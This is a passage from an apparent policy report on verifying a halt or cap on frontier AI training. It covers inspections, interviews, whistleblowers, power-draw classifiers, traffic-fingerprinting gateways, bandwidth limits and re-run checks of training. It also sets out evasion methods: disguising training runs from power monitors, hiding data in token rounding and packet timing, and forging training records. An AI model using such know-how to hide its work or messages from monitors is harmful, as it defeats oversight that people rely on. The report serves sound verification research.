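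Choussat and Khoja respond to the objection that inspectors could steal secrets by arguing that rivals can steal them anyway. Researchers change jobs and talk, intelligence services can bribe or coerce insiders, and AI companies are very hard to defend against hackers. This is partly right, but what a spy steals tends to be incomplete and out of date, whereas an inspector would see all of a company's current work. The company that is ahead would reveal more than it learned. If the agreement later collapsed, its rival would restart the race with much of the leading company's knowledge.

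Model weights are easier to protect than ideas. Copying a model with a trillion weights through an inspector's terminal limited to one megabit a second would take six months, but a training method that took a year to discover might fit on one page of notes. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's findings to protect this kind of knowledge.

Military sites are a bigger gap, since the proposal covers companies. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners at sensitive facilities, and acknowledge that other parties may find this unfair. A state could also use these sites to cheat. With 5,000 chips at lightly inspected military sites, it could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 19 months. After a year of sixfold progress in algorithms, the same chips could match that run's results in a little over three months. An exemption would therefore need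 a small limit on the total number of chips, which would have to shrink as algorithms improve.

A small covert team is harder still to detect. Inspectors at a company would read staff messages on company systems, but a government could move 50 researchers to another building and give them unregistered chips. Choussat and Khoja reply that governments can count chips with confidence by auditing the main suppliers. The smuggling estimates and the roughly one million chips that may stay untraced suggest this is too optimistic, at least for chips made before an agreement.

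Whole-lab inspection could probably show what the known companies are doing, and could start within weeks if both governments wanted it. How much it would reveal about the rest of the country depends on the chip inventory.

### Managed access and the separation of secrets

Sensitive plants have long admitted inspectors without showing them everything. Centrifuge designs are among the most closely guarded secrets in the nuclear industry, yet since the 1980s some enrichment plants have let IAEA inspectors into the centrifuge halls at short notice, along agreed routes. The inspectors look for changes in the pipework that could mean the plant is making weapons-grade uranium, and don't need to know how a centrifuge works inside. Since 1990 the US Defense Department has also run a programme that teaches contractors how to protect unrelated secrets during arms-control inspections.

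At a data centre, managed access might mean covering screens and equipment, keeping inspectors to an agreed route and moving customers' jobs off a rack before inspectors open it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests limiting trial inspections to randomly chosen chips or racks in the largest clusters, and only to check for tampering with remote monitoring equipment. This reveals far less than inspecting a whole lab, but its effectiveness depends on the quality of the monitoring equipment.

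Mark Daley, who proposed "filterability" in War on the Rocks, wants more than a promise that inspectors will ignore what they should not see. To test whether the compliance answer is separate from other secrets, he would ask the same questions many times and combine the answers with other data (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). A report that marks each of 37 opened racks "as declared" reveals little, but photographs of the same racks might show a rival's engineers how the company connects its chips.

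Better analysis makes this problem worse. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warned that technology which improves monitoring can make arms control harder if it also improves espionage. Daley describes a possible cycle in which a state that fears what AI might extract from its data releases less of it, leaving the other side less certain about compliance. The other side's domestic critics then demand more access, which makes the first state more fearful. An AI system that makes whole-lab inspection practical by searching a company's messages for violations can also summarise the company's research plans, which makes inspection more dangerous to accept.

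Daley disagrees with Choussat and Khoja partly because they assume different political conditions. Daley assumes that both countries keep competing and want only advance warning of large training runs. Choussat and Khoja assume a shock severe enough that both would rather lose secrets than continue the race. Full access may be acceptable after such a shock, but it would probably end negotiations between countries that are still competing. Daley's own standard has not yet been met either. The recent work he cites measured and reduced leakage in only six narrow verification tasks, and no filter could stop a rival's spies from learning the same things in another way.

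### Interviews

Large AI projects involve many people who could reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists leave out many builders, suppliers and data-centre staff. Even an employee who does not intend to report anything may contradict the official account in an interview.

Their design addresses both sides' fears. Because a state may bug an employee's home and computer, the developer would regularly send relevant staff to a nearby building that the verifier had secured. All visits would last the same amount of time, so that nobody could identify an informant by how long they stayed. The employee would read the declarations about their own work on a supervised computer whose screen neither side's representative could see, and then say whether they were accurate. Both sides would agree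 on the permitted questions in advance, and the employer could ask its staff afterwards whether the verifier had pressed them for trade secrets. Baker and colleagues say that reliable lie detectors would help, but don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

A cheating state could send impostors to interviews or leave out the people who know most. The verifier could compare the list of interviewees with publication records and social media, and check that each person knows what someone in that job should know. It could also seek out specialists whose help the state would need to cheat. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, so interviewing most of them is conceivable.

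Scher and colleagues propose that American and Chinese officials interview AI researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They would also let the researcher's home state oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but few people will expose a government secret with one of its officials in the room. This pressure was strong in Iraq even though the UN had given weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqis in private and to take them and their families abroad. In March 2003 Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, reported that only 10 of the 38 people they had asked for interviews had accepted on the inspectors' terms.

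### Whistleblowers

The evidence on who becomes a whistleblower, and what happens to them, comes mostly from companies and government agencies in democracies. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined cases from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries. At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers were insiders, and at least 87 percent seemed to have moral motives. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, and four of the 30 received death threats.

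Beri and Baker recommend anonymous reporting, legal protection for whistleblowers, advice for people who are unsure whether to report, and enough staff to sort the tips. They also recommend rewards of perhaps 10 to 30 percent of any resulting penalty, as in American financial regulation. A treaty breach may produce no fine to share, so the parties would need a reward fund. Baker and colleagues propose paying only for claims that the verifier can confirm independently, to discourage false accusations.

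Beri and Baker acknowledge that the sample is biased, since it contains only well-known cases in which somebody did report, and 73 percent of them are American. At least two thirds of the whistleblowers first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. A year is quick for a three-year fraud but far too slow for a 29-day training run. Whistleblowers are more likely to be useful against a secret data centre, because builders and suppliers would know about it long before training began.

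The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people know of it and how loyal they are. The table assumes that each of these people decides independently whether to report it within a year.

| Chance that one person reports | 300 people know | 20 people know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 95 percent | 18 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 26 percent | 2 percent |

These probabilities are invented, and real people influence one another, but the pattern is discouraging. A state would choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely. AI makes it easier to keep the team small by doing work that once needed more engineers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. The cheating state could remove this behaviour, but the person who removed it could also reveal the violation.

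Legal protection for whistleblowers in the United States is patchy. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds whistleblower provisions in more than fifty federal statutes, most of them written for other industries. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, so an employee who reported the release might not be protected. Federal contractors can report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) doubts that an employee could easily prove such a danger when experts disagree about the risks of AI.

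California's SB 53 has closed part of this gap since January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to manage serious safety risks if they reasonably believe that their company's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe and report it to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to foreign inspectors. An American who gave inspectors company secrets could face a lawsuit or prosecution, and a Chinese engineer who did the same could face espionage charges. Both countries would therefore have to change their domestic law before a treaty's whistleblower programme could work.

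The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent reports of violations, make retaliation a breach of the treaty, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Asylum can protect an engineer who gets out with a spouse and children, but it does little for parents who stay behind or colleagues whom the police suspect of helping. A government could also imprison a relative for tax evasion and deny any connection to the whistleblowing, and it could staff a secret project with people who have close family at home. A lack of reports from employees in such a country is therefore weak evidence that it is complying.

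### Who would employ the inspectors

Avellar and Grunewald consider three possible employers for export-control inspectors: the US Commerce Department, the exporting companies and independent auditors accredited by the government. The department has too few staff, and no accreditation system for auditors exists yet. Private auditors might satisfy an American regulator, but neither Washington nor Beijing would trust a firm accredited by the other.

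An international agency would look more neutral but would take time to build. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, rates even compulsory lists of data-centre hardware as having low short-term feasibility, because they need a central body with the power to demand them. The IAEA took more than a decade after its founding to settle its model inspection agreement. Scher and colleagues combine a central technical body with separate American and Chinese verification efforts, which would each receive all the information the body collected. This arrangement seems the most realistic, since neither government is likely to rely solely on an agency's findings when its security is at stake.

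Resident inspection would need about ten people per site to keep two inspectors on duty around the clock. Covering the 335 to 1,325 data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents would take 3,350 to 13,250 people, not counting staff for smaller sites. The inspectors would need to understand AI hardware and training well enough to detect deception, and AI companies pay people with those skills far more than governments do.

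Inspectors could start training before a treaty is in place. Avellar and Grunewald see export-control checks as a chance to test methods that a later agreement could use. Each country could also send trainees into its own data centres, have the operators hide replica racks or an undeclared computing job, and record how often the trainees found them.

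## Power sensors and network taps

Inspectors can see what chips are doing only during visits. Sensors on the power supply and taps on the network cables can collect evidence between visits. They can be fitted to existing data centres and do not rely on security features inside AI chips that a rival may have designed or tampered with.

### A ledger of chip-hours

Compute accounting works like the annual balance of chips, but counts chip-hours (one chip available for one hour). The ledger below covers 30 days at a hypothetical data centre with 100,000 chips.

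| Entry | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity (100,000 chips × 720 hours) | 72.0 |
| Declared inference for customers | − 50.0 |
| Declared small training jobs | − 10.0 |
| Declared idle time | − 9.0 |
| Chips under repair | − 0.8 |
| Unexplained remainder | 2.2 (3 percent) |

A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, so this site would need more than two and a half years to hide such a run in its remainder. But if a country with 6.5 million chips had the same 3 percent remainder at every site, it would have 143 million unexplained chip-hours a month, enough for two such runs. The ledger's national remainder therefore has to be below 0.12 percent, the same standard as for the chip count.

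A careful cheat would overstate its permitted work so that no chip-hours were left unaccounted for. If the inference for customers really took 40 million chip-hours a month, the operator would have 10 million a month to spare, enough for a forbidden run in seven months, and the ledger would still balance. Baker and colleagues would therefore look for three physical signs of undeclared work: declared jobs that run more slowly than they should, chips that use more power than those jobs need, and power readings with the wrong pattern. Checking for these signs would not prove that the declared work took place, so the verifier would also have to re-run a sample of it.

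### How much hidden work a power meter can rule out

Every calculation uses energy, so a meter on the power cable seems an obvious way to check the ledger. The total it records is

energy = (declared operations × energy per declared operation) + (hidden operations × energy per hidden operation) + overhead

The verifier knows the total energy used and the declared number of operations, but the operator controls everything else that affects energy use. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the resulting variation on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip. The energy per operation ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, mostly because of the number format, which sets how many bits the chip uses for each number. Even within one format, it varied by a factor of two depending on the numbers being multiplied. An idle chip drew between 63 and 96 watts. If the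 declared work uses less energy than the verifier has to allow for, the operator can use the difference for hidden work.

The table shows the largest amount of hidden work that the meter could not rule out, as a multiple of the chip's full capacity for declared work. The last column scales these figures up to 100,000 of the faster chips in the earlier calculations. This is a crude extrapolation, because the measurements were made on single chips.

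| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work not excluded | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the format of the declared work | 1.16 | 10 days |
| Also the energy that the declared work needs, from re-running it | 0.34 | 34 days |
| Also that hidden work costs as much energy as running a real language model | 0.071 | 163 days |
| Also that the chips were never cold | 0.059 | 196 days |

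The first figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. It is a worst case that assumes every condition favors the cheat. When Kimpson and colleagues built actual cheating runs that used the same energy as honest ones, they hid up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity, which is still far too much for a ledger that has to balance to within a few percent.

The lower rows depend on conditions that a verifier may not be able to meet. Re-running the work helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed at which the operator's chips ran, and nobody yet has a trustworthy way to observe clock speed from outside. Without that information, the figure stays at about 1. The last two rows also depend on assumptions about what a cheat would do. Total energy is therefore a weak check on the amount of computing, but changes in power over time can show what kind of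 work the chips are doing.

### The rhythm of training

In each training step, the chips run a batch of data through the model, work out how each weight should change, and update the weights. Working out the changes takes about twice as much calculation as running the data through, so training uses roughly three times as much energy per word as inference. The chips in a large cluster do this in unison. Their power draw is high while they calculate and drops by about 30 percent while they exchange results, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle because customers' requests arrive and finish at different times.

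A program called a classifier can learn from many examples to use this signal to tell training apart from inference and other work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested this using nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time about whether a chip was training a model. It wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work, which would mean about 3,000 flagged chips at any moment at a site with 100,000 chips doing only inference.

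They then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier in response. The classifier caught every disguise once it had seen examples. It usually did well against new disguises too, but in the last round, when the evader could study the previous classifier, it caught only 43 to 87 percent. Training spread over several chips was much harder to disguise, with detection rates of 99.6 percent or more. This is encouraging because any large forbidden run would use many chips.

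All these results assume the readings are genuine. The operator's own software reports them, so a dishonest operator could replay readings from an innocent job. Rahman and Tajdari say a real system would need tamper-resistant chips to prevent this.

A sensor outside the chip can help identify what kind of work the chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The most recognisable part of training was the weight update, which shows up as a brief, deep dip in power.

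They also tested four types of disguise, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. They tested a classifier on each type after training it on the other three, and it caught three of the four types at least 99 percent of the time. The fourth type mixed a light form of training with a lot of ordinary inference, and the classifier caught it only 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looked for the dip raised this to at least 98 percent. A determined state would have more time than two researchers to look for a better disguise, though the disguise would probably still slow its training.

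### Checking against recordings of permitted work

A classifier can detect only the kinds of cheating that its designers thought of, or similar ones. The verifier could instead record what the permitted work looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. A cheater would then have to make forbidden work look like the declared work, which is harder than making it not look like training.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested this on one H200 with a similar current probe. He recorded 23.4 hours of work, using a small language model with 168 million weights. The detector learned only from recordings of three permitted activities: reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. It scored each five-second stretch of current by how unusual it looked, and raised an alarm if three of five overlapping stretches scored too high.

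On the test day, the chip alternated between permitted inference and hidden training, in episodes lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The detector caught all 188 episodes. An alarm was already active when 47 of them began, and the median delay for the other 141 was 3 seconds. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. These are excellent results, but none of the disguises had been designed to beat this detector, and the test did not include the disguise that gave Gargiulo and Kulp the most trouble.

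An alarm means only that the work doesn't match the declaration. The detector signaled an alarm almost constantly during undeclared work unrelated to AI. Under a treaty, inspectors would have to find out whether an alarm came from forbidden training, an unusual customer or a mistake in the declaration.

Kimpson tested two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One detected all three runs in which training was hidden alongside inference, but it also labelled every stretch of permitted prompt-reading as training. The other rarely made that mistake but missed one of the hidden runs completely. A verifier could not have predicted from the classifiers themselves which of these errors to expect.

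The recordings are the obvious target for anyone trying to cheat. If they leave out a permitted activity, the detector usually raises constant alarms, which the verifier soon notices, but forbidden work included in the recordings may leave the detector silent and seemingly working properly. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording sessions, protect the files afterwards and regularly test the detector with known examples of training, including ones that closely resemble permitted work.

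### From one chip to a whole site

At one false alarm per 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day (100,000 × 24 ÷ 8.8). This estimate is uncertain because the chip was busy for only 28 minutes of the 8.8 hours. It raised no false alarms in those 28 minutes, but such a short test is consistent with a rate of up to 6.3 an hour. At that rate, 100,000 busy chips would produce about 15 million false alarms a day.

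If inspectors can investigate one false alarm a day at each site, the verifier has to cut 270,000 false alarms to one without missing a real violation. A large training run uses many chips at once, which makes this easier. If each false alarm lasts ten seconds, about 32 of the 100,000 chips would be giving false alarms at any moment. If the false alarms were independent, that number would practically never reach 100, whereas a hidden run on 1,000 chips would set off about 1,000 alarms together. A run on fewer than 100 chips might escape detection, but it would need at least 79 years to do 10²⁶ operations.

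In practice, false alarms would often not be independent, because a software update or a new model could change the power pattern of thousands of chips at once. In one of Kimpson's side experiments, a detector based on a few minutes of recordings from a single day flagged 29 percent of the same permitted work on other days. A detector based on recordings from several days did much better, but he tested only one model. A company that serves dozens of models would have to declare and record each new kind of work before using it, and nobody knows how much effort that would take.

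Another option is to put one meter on the whole building and look for the common rhythm of a large training run. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this on simulated data. The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so the paper uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy for following a faint tone whose pitch wanders. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings.

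The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second, because slower readings hide the load's rhythm. This may explain why Koopmanschap and Barten found that a constant load of 10 MW does not identify a site as an AI data centre from outside. An electricity company's billing meter would show the size of the load but not its rhythm.

Of the eight types of disguise in the simulations, only making the training steps very irregular worked well. Its best version hid 73 percent of the five-minute windows. But a training run lasts for weeks, so the verifier can combine weak evidence from many windows. Over a full day, the method caught 87 percent of the runs with this disguise, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent per day of monitoring. If verifiers used it at all of the roughly 1,325 data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, they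 would get one or two false alarms a day worldwide, which inspectors could handle.

Disguising a training run also takes more computing. In experiments with a very small model, irregular training needed 93 percent more to reach the same result. If that held for a large model, a 29-day run would take 56 days, giving the verifier more time to find it. But 25 of the 200 disguised runs in the simulation would have stayed hidden no matter how long the meter ran, and a state could test its disguise on its own meter first.

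Nobody outside the industry has tested the method on a real site, partly because companies treat detailed power data as proprietary. Batteries between the chips and the meter could also smooth out the rhythm in power draw, and some operators may install them only to protect the grid from large swings in demand. The verifier could add a second meter between the batteries and the chips, unless the batteries are inside the racks. Some permitted work also has a regular rhythm, and the method cannot distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one. It is therefore much better suited to verifying a halt to training than a cap.

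Sensors closer to the chips would give more detail. Baker and colleagues think that small margins of error might require a sensor for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions. One per rack would be much cheaper but less precise. They think external sensors would be most useful in the early years of an agreement, while a violation still needs a lot of computing and a small share of undeclared computing is tolerable.

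### Fingerprinting the traffic

A cheat gains little from hidden work unless the results leave the building. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) have designed a "Secure Gateway Device" to check everything that crosses a data centre's boundary. The device relies on hashes, which are short codes computed from data. Changing a single character of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.

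The procedure has four steps:

1. The operator disconnects the AI chips from the outside world, except through cables that pass through the device.
2. The device computes hashes of all incoming and outgoing data and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
3. The operator stores the data.
4. The verifier later picks some hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work would have produced it.

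The operator has to commit to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will choose. If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them, then

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96 percent chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1 percent of its records (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰). The same number of checks works for a site with a million records or a trillion.

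Whether 0.1 percent is good enough depends on how much data a cheating operator wants to smuggle out. Cankaya and colleagues consider a site with 200,000 chips that each generate 2,000 tokens a second, with about 200 bytes of packaging around each token. It would send out about 7 million gigabytes a day. A model with a trillion weights is about 2,000 gigabytes, or 0.03 percent of a day's output. If the operator sent the model out in one day, hidden in false records of ordinary size, a verifier making 3,200 checks that day would have a 60 percent chance of catching at least one false record, and would need about 11,000 checks for a 96 percent chance.

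### Avoiding a jointly trusted processor

A device on every cable out of a rival's data centre would be ideal for spying. The verifier, in turn, worries that the operator might tamper with the device to make it approve false data. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple, published design, oversee its manufacture and scan the finished devices. Such checks are difficult with advanced chips, because a manufacturer can make changes too small for most inspections to find.

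The gateway design avoids this problem by letting each side use its own processors and watch the other's output. The verifier's processor computes the hashes and sends them down an optical fibre. A passive splitter diverts part of the light to the operator, who can then recompute the hashes and confirm that the verifier is receiving nothing else. Both sides can trust the splitter because it is a piece of glass, with no electronics or software to hack. Other splitters let the verifier check the operator's equipment in the same way.

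A cheat could hide messages in innocent-looking traffic by encoding them in the timing of data packets or in details of their headers, such as random connection numbers. The device therefore releases packets on a fixed schedule and replaces those numbers with new random ones. Neither side can be allowed to choose the new numbers, so each secretly commits to a number, both then reveal theirs, and the device combines them. If one side commits to 0110 and the other to 1010, the device writes a 1 where the digits differ and a 0 where they match, which gives 1100. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

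### What the gateway cannot yet do

Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device. They think a small engineering team could make a demonstration version in a few months, and similar parts already work at high speed in other networks. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000 megabits a second.

The biggest unsolved problem is hidden messages in a model's answers. Rounding differences can make an AI chip give slightly different results for the same question, so a verifier who re-runs the work has to accept small mismatches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cheating operator could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At the site with 200,000 chips, this comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a 1,000-gigabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes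 that the site is fully busy and the operator controls every answer. Software that makes AI chips give exactly repeatable results would remove most of this hidden capacity, and some developers already use it.

Much smaller leaks may matter too. A hidden AI system might spend months on a weapon design or a new training method and produce only a few pages of results. At 40 megabits a second, sending a page of text would take less than a thousandth of a second. Even the smallest channel that Cankaya and colleagues consider, faked hardware failures, could carry about 1,000 bits a day, or roughly a page every two weeks. The device also doesn't limit secret messages sent into the data centre, and it is useless if the operator has a concealed radio or an extra cable.

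Network taps inside the data centre could detect hidden work directly, because training produces distinctive traffic between the chips. But the fastest connections are often built into the same packages as the chips, so tapping all of them would mean redesigning some of the industry's most advanced hardware. Taps further out are easier to install but capture less.

### Limiting bandwidth between groups of chips

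Under a halt to training, the verifier could restrict the traffic between groups of chips instead of analysing it. Scher and Thiergart suggest a limit using the example of Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta trained on groups of 128 chips. Each group had to send and receive about 810 gigabytes of proposed changes to the weights every 6.2 seconds. When the same group does inference, it mostly exchanges text.

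| Use of a 128-chip group | Data each way per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 gigabytes |
| Training with much less communication (estimate) | 13 megabytes |
| Suggested limit | 125 kilobytes |
| Inference with text | 85 kilobytes |

Ordinary training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference, so the limit would stop it. Sending the changes from a single training step would take 75 days. Loading a new model onto the chips would take just as long, so operators would need supervised periods of full bandwidth, perhaps once every two days.

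Scher and Thiergart think engineers could have such bandwidth limits ready in less than two years. Getting around a cable that cannot carry the data needed for training would be much harder than disguising training in a power meter's readings. The verifier would still have to make sure that the groups of chips had no other way to communicate.

Distributed training, which could spread a run over many sites, weakens this limit. In the experiments that Scher and Thiergart reviewed, groups of chips combined their results only once every 100 or more steps, and other researchers compressed the data about 100-fold. If these two savings multiply, which nobody had shown, they would cut the traffic by a factor of 10,000, to the 13 megabytes in the table. The gap between training and the suggested limit would then shrink from about a million-fold to about a hundred-fold, and another 100-fold saving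 would close it. The estimate is rough, partly because researchers had tried less frequent sharing only on models with up to 7 billion weights, and only up to about 1 billion in comparisons that accounted for the total computing used.

The groups could also divide the model itself, with each handling a few layers and passing its results to the next. At the suggested limit, this would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's run, even with 100-fold compression. The limit would hinder reinforcement learning much less. It would also rule out many image and video generation services, so operators would have to run those on separate machines under closer supervision.

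Negotiators would have some room to tighten the limit as training methods improve. The 85-kilobyte figure assumes 17 bits for each token, and Scher and Thiergart expect that compression could reduce this to less than one bit. Inference would then need about 5 kilobytes a second, and the limit could fall to a seventeenth of its original level without slowing text services. Smaller groups would also make training harder, but groups that are too small cannot run the largest models efficiently.

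## Re-running work, cryptographic proofs and secure chips

Power meters and network taps can show how busy a data centre was and roughly what kind of work it did, but an operator can still describe that work falsely. To check the description, a verifier has to connect it to particular weights, data and code, which no leading developer will hand to a rival. The verifier could repeat some of the work on computers that both sides guard, ask for a mathematical proof of the result, or rely on security features in the chips that did the work.

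### Repeating a sample of the work

During a training run, the developer regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and records the order of the data and any random numbers it used. It gives the verifier a hash of each record, so it cannot change the records later undetected. The verifier picks stretches of the run at random. A trusted cluster starts from the checkpoint before each stretch, repeats the declared steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

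In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed checking a model's training by re-running parts of it. They called this "proof-of-learning" and meant it partly to settle disputes over who had trained a model. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea to verify compliance with rules on large training runs. He proposed that chips securely log values as they work, so that a developer would have to declare a training run that reproduces the logged values.

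In the design by Baker and colleagues, the verifier supplies and operates the trusted cluster, so it can trust the results. The developer controls the room around the cluster, blocks radio signals, searches people on their way out and limits how much data leaves. The cluster's output could be as short as "match" or "no match".

A fairly small cluster can check a large training run by repeating a random sample of its steps. Suppose 100,000 chips train a model for 29 days and complete a step every 10 seconds, or about 250,000 steps. Each step takes 278 chip-hours, so a trusted cluster with 100 chips could repeat one in 2.8 hours and 250 in 29 days. The verifier would have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one falsified step if the developer had falsified 1 percent of them, but only a 22 percent chance if it had falsified 0.1 percent.

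Storage is a bigger problem. A checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights takes up at least 2 terabytes, so saving one at every step would fill 500 petabytes. Saving one every 2,000 steps would need only 250 terabytes, but the trusted cluster would have to repeat 2,000 steps for each check, which would take its 100 chips nearly eight months. The developer could instead send a hash at every step, save few checkpoints, and recreate the missing ones on its own chips when the verifier asks. That works only if repeating a calculation gives exactly the same numbers, but AI chips often give different ones.

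### Why honest repeats differ

Computers store most numbers in AI models with a limited number of digits and round after each operation. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the type of chip, the software and which part of the calculation finishes first. In a language model, one slightly different number can change a word, and every later word may change too.

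Developers can force a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that this slowed the training of a model with 7 billion weights by 1.6 to 8.2 percent on eight chips. But for one common way of dividing a model among chips, the available settings cut bandwidth by 64 to 89 percent. Inference is easier to repeat. Baker and colleagues list six causes of variation and find a fairly simple remedy for each. The causes include random sampling and the mix of other customers' requests that a chip processes at the same time. The usual remedy for rounding is to convert the model to whole numbers, which give the same sum in any order.

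The alternative is to tolerate small differences. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran honest training on ten chips and measured how far the proposed changes to the weights differed. A verifier using their method treats anything beyond that range as cheating. In their tests, the method caught every case of skipped data, outdated updates, reduced precision and altered data. They also tested an attack meant to change how the model answered particular questions while staying within the permitted range. It never succeeded against their method, but it beat proof-of-learning and two other older methods in at least one setting each. Checking increased the computation required by 14.3 percent.

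A tolerance also causes false alarms. Su and colleagues wrongly rejected just under 0.5 percent of honest work in their worst case with fixed settings. At 0.5 percent per check, a verifier making 250 checks on an honest run would have a 71 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The verifier would need to repeat suspicious stretches, perhaps on different hardware, before accusing anyone.

OVIG is for customers who pay a cloud company to adapt an existing model. The company leaves a deposit that it loses if it cheats, and its data does not stay private in a dispute. Losing a deposit would hardly deter a government that expected a lasting military advantage, and neither a government nor a leading developer would accept the loss of privacy.

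*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the privacy problem with AFTUNE, a system that divides training into blocks of, for example, four layers of the model over three steps. The cloud company sends the customer hashes of the numbers at the edges of each block. The customer picks some blocks, and a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of an ordinary processor, repeats them and reports only whether the results match. The weights never leave the company. Jin and colleagues assume that nobody can break into the enclave, which is a strong assumption when a state owns the building that houses it. A trusted cluster could repeat the same blocks without relying on the enclave, and would need only enough memory for a few layers at a time.

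### Records that match but are false

A matching result does not quite prove that the developer did the work. Baker and colleagues give the example of "training" code that copies finished weights out of a file labelled as data. The trusted cluster would run the code, get the declared weights and report a match. A developer could also join the records of two different runs. If that leaves only one false step among the 250,000, 250 random checks have a 0.1 percent chance of finding it.

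Several tests that need little computation make such tricks harder. The verifier can check every step for a sudden jump in the weights, require the code to have the normal structure of training code, and test whether each checkpoint has partly memorised the most recent training data. The strongest defence is probably for the verifier to help choose the random starting weights and the order of the data, since a forger would then have to make false records fit choices it did not control.

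That defence suits pretraining, where the data exist in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own data during the run, so nobody can shuffle that data beforehand. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the developer generated the data instead, but acknowledge that researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments and that someone may find a new attack.

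False records can also distort compute accounting. A developer could declare the same customer requests twice, or declare answers that a much smaller model can predict, and use the chip-hours it saved for something else. The verifier can look for duplicates and ask for the model's intermediate numbers as well as its answers. *TOPLOC* does this for inference with little overhead by reducing those numbers to a compact fingerprint. In its tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or number format, even across different types of chip. But the verifier still needs access to the model to check the fingerprint, so between rivals the check would have to run in a trusted cluster.

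### How a cryptographic proof works

A cryptographic proof lets the verifier check a result without repeating the work or seeing the weights. The developer publishes a commitment, such as a hash of the weights. It then runs the model and produces the proof, a file showing that the committed weights turn a given prompt into a given answer. The proof system is sound if a false statement has only a negligible chance of passing the check. It is zero-knowledge if the file reveals nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the statement.

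A method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s shows how checking can be so much cheaper than computing. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a developer claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Ordinary multiplication takes about 10¹² individual multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random column of numbers, *r*, and check whether

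A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes about 3 × 10⁸ multiplications, over 3,000 times fewer. If C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. When the arithmetic uses whole numbers that wrap round at a prime close to 2⁶⁴, the chance that a wrong C passes is less than one in 10¹⁹.

The developer must commit to C before it learns *r*. Otherwise, it could choose a wrong C that passes the check. Modern systems therefore calculate the random numbers from a hash of the commitments, so the two sides don't have to exchange messages. They apply related checks to every layer of the model and use random numbers to mask the values they reveal. The mathematics requires exact arithmetic, so most systems first convert the model to whole numbers.

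### FlashProve
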